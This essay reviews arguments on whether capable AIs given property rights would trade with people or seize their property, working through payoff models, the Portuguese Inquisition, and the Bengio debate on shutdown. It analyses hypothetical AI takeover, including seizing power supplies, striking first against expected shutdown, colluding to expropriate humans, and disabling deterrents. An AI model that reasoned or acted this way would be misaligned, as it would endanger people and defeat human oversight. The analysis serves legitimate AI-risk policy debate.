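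There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where they traded in the past. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is better evidence that trade reduces conflict, because peaceful cities may also attract trade. But in both cases both sides were people, and neither could do all of the other's work.

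### What people would have to sell

Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs might hire people even if AIs could do every job better, because people could still have a comparative advantage, which is the ability to do a job while giving up less than somebody else would. A lawyer who earns 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose 500 dollars of legal work. She does better to pay an accountant 300 dollars, even though he is slower. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its computing power on primes.

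Copying complicates this, because an AI isn't short of time as the lawyer is. It can run another copy to look after the servers if it has the chips and the electricity. If it lacks chips, people are useful because they don't need any. If it lacks energy, people compete with it for the thing it values most. Suppose a job takes an AI 1 unit of energy, and a person needs 3 units to stay alive while doing it. The AI should do the job itself and use the other 2 units to look for primes. Salib and Goldstein accept that in such a case the AI would do best to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

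Even if chips are the bottleneck, wages could be very low. No AI would pay a person more for a job than the cost of running chips to do it. If that cost keeps falling, the most a person can earn from the job falls too, perhaps below the price of food.

*Comparative advantage and AI* points out that the law of comparative advantage assumes each side has the option of being left alone. The law shows only that two parties can do at least as well by trading as by ignoring each other. The stronger one might do better still by killing the other and taking its things. European colonists, for example, traded with Native Americans on a large scale and still took most of the land.

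### Trade or seizure

So an AI has to compare what it would earn from trading with people with what it would get by robbing them. Suppose the trade is worth 1 a period and each period counts for 0.95 of the one before. The trade is then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 in all. Robbing people pays if

*S* > 20 + *P*,

where *S* is what the AI gets from the seizure after the cost of fighting, and *P* is the penalty that other AIs would impose.

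Suppose *S* is 50. If the other AIs don't care whether the AI seizes people's property, *P* is zero and the AI does better by seizing. If it also earns 2 a period from trade with other AIs, and they would all stop trading with it after a seizure, *P* is 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40. Seizure then gains 50 and loses 60, so the AI leaves people's property alone. If the others would stop trading with it only some of the time, the chance that they do so must be above 75 percent to deter it.

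Much of the disagreement about whether people's property would be safe is about the penalty *P*. Yudkowsky and Soares put it at or near zero, while Guive and Hanson think it could be large, because every owner has reason to fear being robbed next. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves it out because it treats all AIs as one player. They think this may be realistic, since the first AI of this kind might run as millions of copies with the same goals. Their case for peace therefore depends on trade (the 20 in the example) and the losses from fighting.

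*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models the comparison as a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down first. If the AI expects to gain less from confrontation than from peace, mutual trust can be an equilibrium. Otherwise the only equilibrium is conflict. The AI's incentive to fight also grows if it expects people to attack. In the example above, suppose there is a 10 percent chance each period that people will shut the AI down. Each future period then counts for 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 as much as the one before, and the value of the trade falls from 20 to about 6.9. People who stay ready to shut the AI down may thus give it more reason to strike first. The value would fall by the same amount if the AI expected no shutdown but people's work lost 10 percent of its value every period.

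History offers some guidance about *P*, because rulers have often protected the property of some subjects and taken that of others. Salib and Goldstein quote the historian Pieter Emmer on the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued New Christians (converts from Judaism and their descendants) and knew that many merchants among them were wealthy. Its victims had to surrender all their assets, which it used to find more victims. A foreign merchant who had given credit to one of them couldn't recover the money once the debtor was in prison. Foreigners therefore became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants, and Emmer says the Inquisition tended to stifle all trade.

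The outsiders did impose a penalty, because they had a financial stake in the victims, as the farmer has in the hen. But the Inquisition carried on. It kept the assets it took, while merchants and the country as a whole lost trade, and in Emmer's account the king and the nobility could do little to stop it. A penalty protects people only if it falls on whoever decides to rob them. Salib and Goldstein also mention Edward I's expulsion of the Jews from England, which they connect with loans he owed them, though they cite no historian for the motive.

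AIs could weaken the penalty further. Foreign merchants avoided everyone because they couldn't be sure whom the Inquisition would arrest next. If AIs could inspect each other's minds, they might confirm that a partner would rob people but never an AI, and they would have no reason to avoid that partner. The openness that lets AIs trust each other could remove one of people's protections.

AIs with a stake in people might still object, but the others could pay them off. Suppose 50 of the thousand AIs each do trade worth 20 with people, and people's property is worth 10,000. If the others took the property, the 50 would lose 1,000 in total. The others could compensate them fully and still have 9,000 to share. But they would first have to agree on the shares, and they may never manage to, because a new majority could always form to change the split. People might therefore be safer among many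 quarrelsome AIs than among a few that cooperate well.

People could also try to reduce *S*. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked. This would hurt AIs much more than people, who can do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. If the system cut the value of a seizure from 50 to 15, the AI would prefer the trade worth 20 even if *P* were zero. But the AI would have to believe that people would use the system and that it couldn't disable the system first.

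### When AIs grow rich

The rights that give AIs a reason to keep the peace would also let them grow stronger. An AI could spend its earnings on chips, research, weapons or political influence until it no longer had anything to fear from people or any use for them. Salib and Goldstein say that for this to happen, the AI must start with moderate power, be able to use its rights to gain more, and gain so much that neither trade nor the risk of war restrains it. They still think rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because conflict is practically certain without rights. But that certainty comes from the payoffs they chose for the first game. Critics can also reply that developers are trying to build just the kind of AI that the three conditions describe.

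Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AIs would have no right to improve or copy themselves without oversight, and no general right to privacy. The law could punish an AI that owns property by fining it or revoking a licence, as well as by shutting it down. As the AIs became more capable, these duties would matter more and be harder to enforce.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio opposes giving AIs any rights. In a Guardian interview quoted in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose*, he calls the idea a huge mistake, because it would eventually mean that "we're not allowed to shut them down". The article replies that human rights law has always balanced the rights of different groups, and never requires one group to give up all of its own. Salib and Goldstein expect people to override AI rights anyway if AIs did something very frightening. That answers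 Bengio's worry but weakens their own argument, because an AI has less reason to rely on rights that people will withdraw when alarmed. The rights would have to be hard enough to revoke that AIs trusted them, while still letting people act in an emergency.

People could also lose their property without any theft. In a forum discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a reader asked whether capable AIs with property rights would soon own everything. A co-author replied that this depends largely on whether people keep an advantage in producing something. Suppose a family owns land worth 100, earns nothing, and needs 5 a year to live. If it sells a little land each year to AIs that can use it more profitably, it will have none left after 20 years, even if every sale is voluntary and the courts are honest. The family could keep its land if renting it out brought in at least 5 a year, but families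 who own nothing would have no rent to live on. They would need transfers funded by taxes on AIs' wealth, and so some say in how that wealth is taxed.

Salib and Goldstein note that private rights can be secure without political ones. Foreign companies and non-citizen immigrants can enforce contracts in American courts, though non-citizens can't vote in federal elections. Few governments tax such groups so heavily that their property becomes worthless, because that would destroy the gains from dealing with them. They offer this example to reassure people that AIs could manage without the vote. If AIs came to run most of the economy and the government, people would be in the foreigners' position, and their property would be safe as long as dealing with them was worth more to the AIs than taking it.
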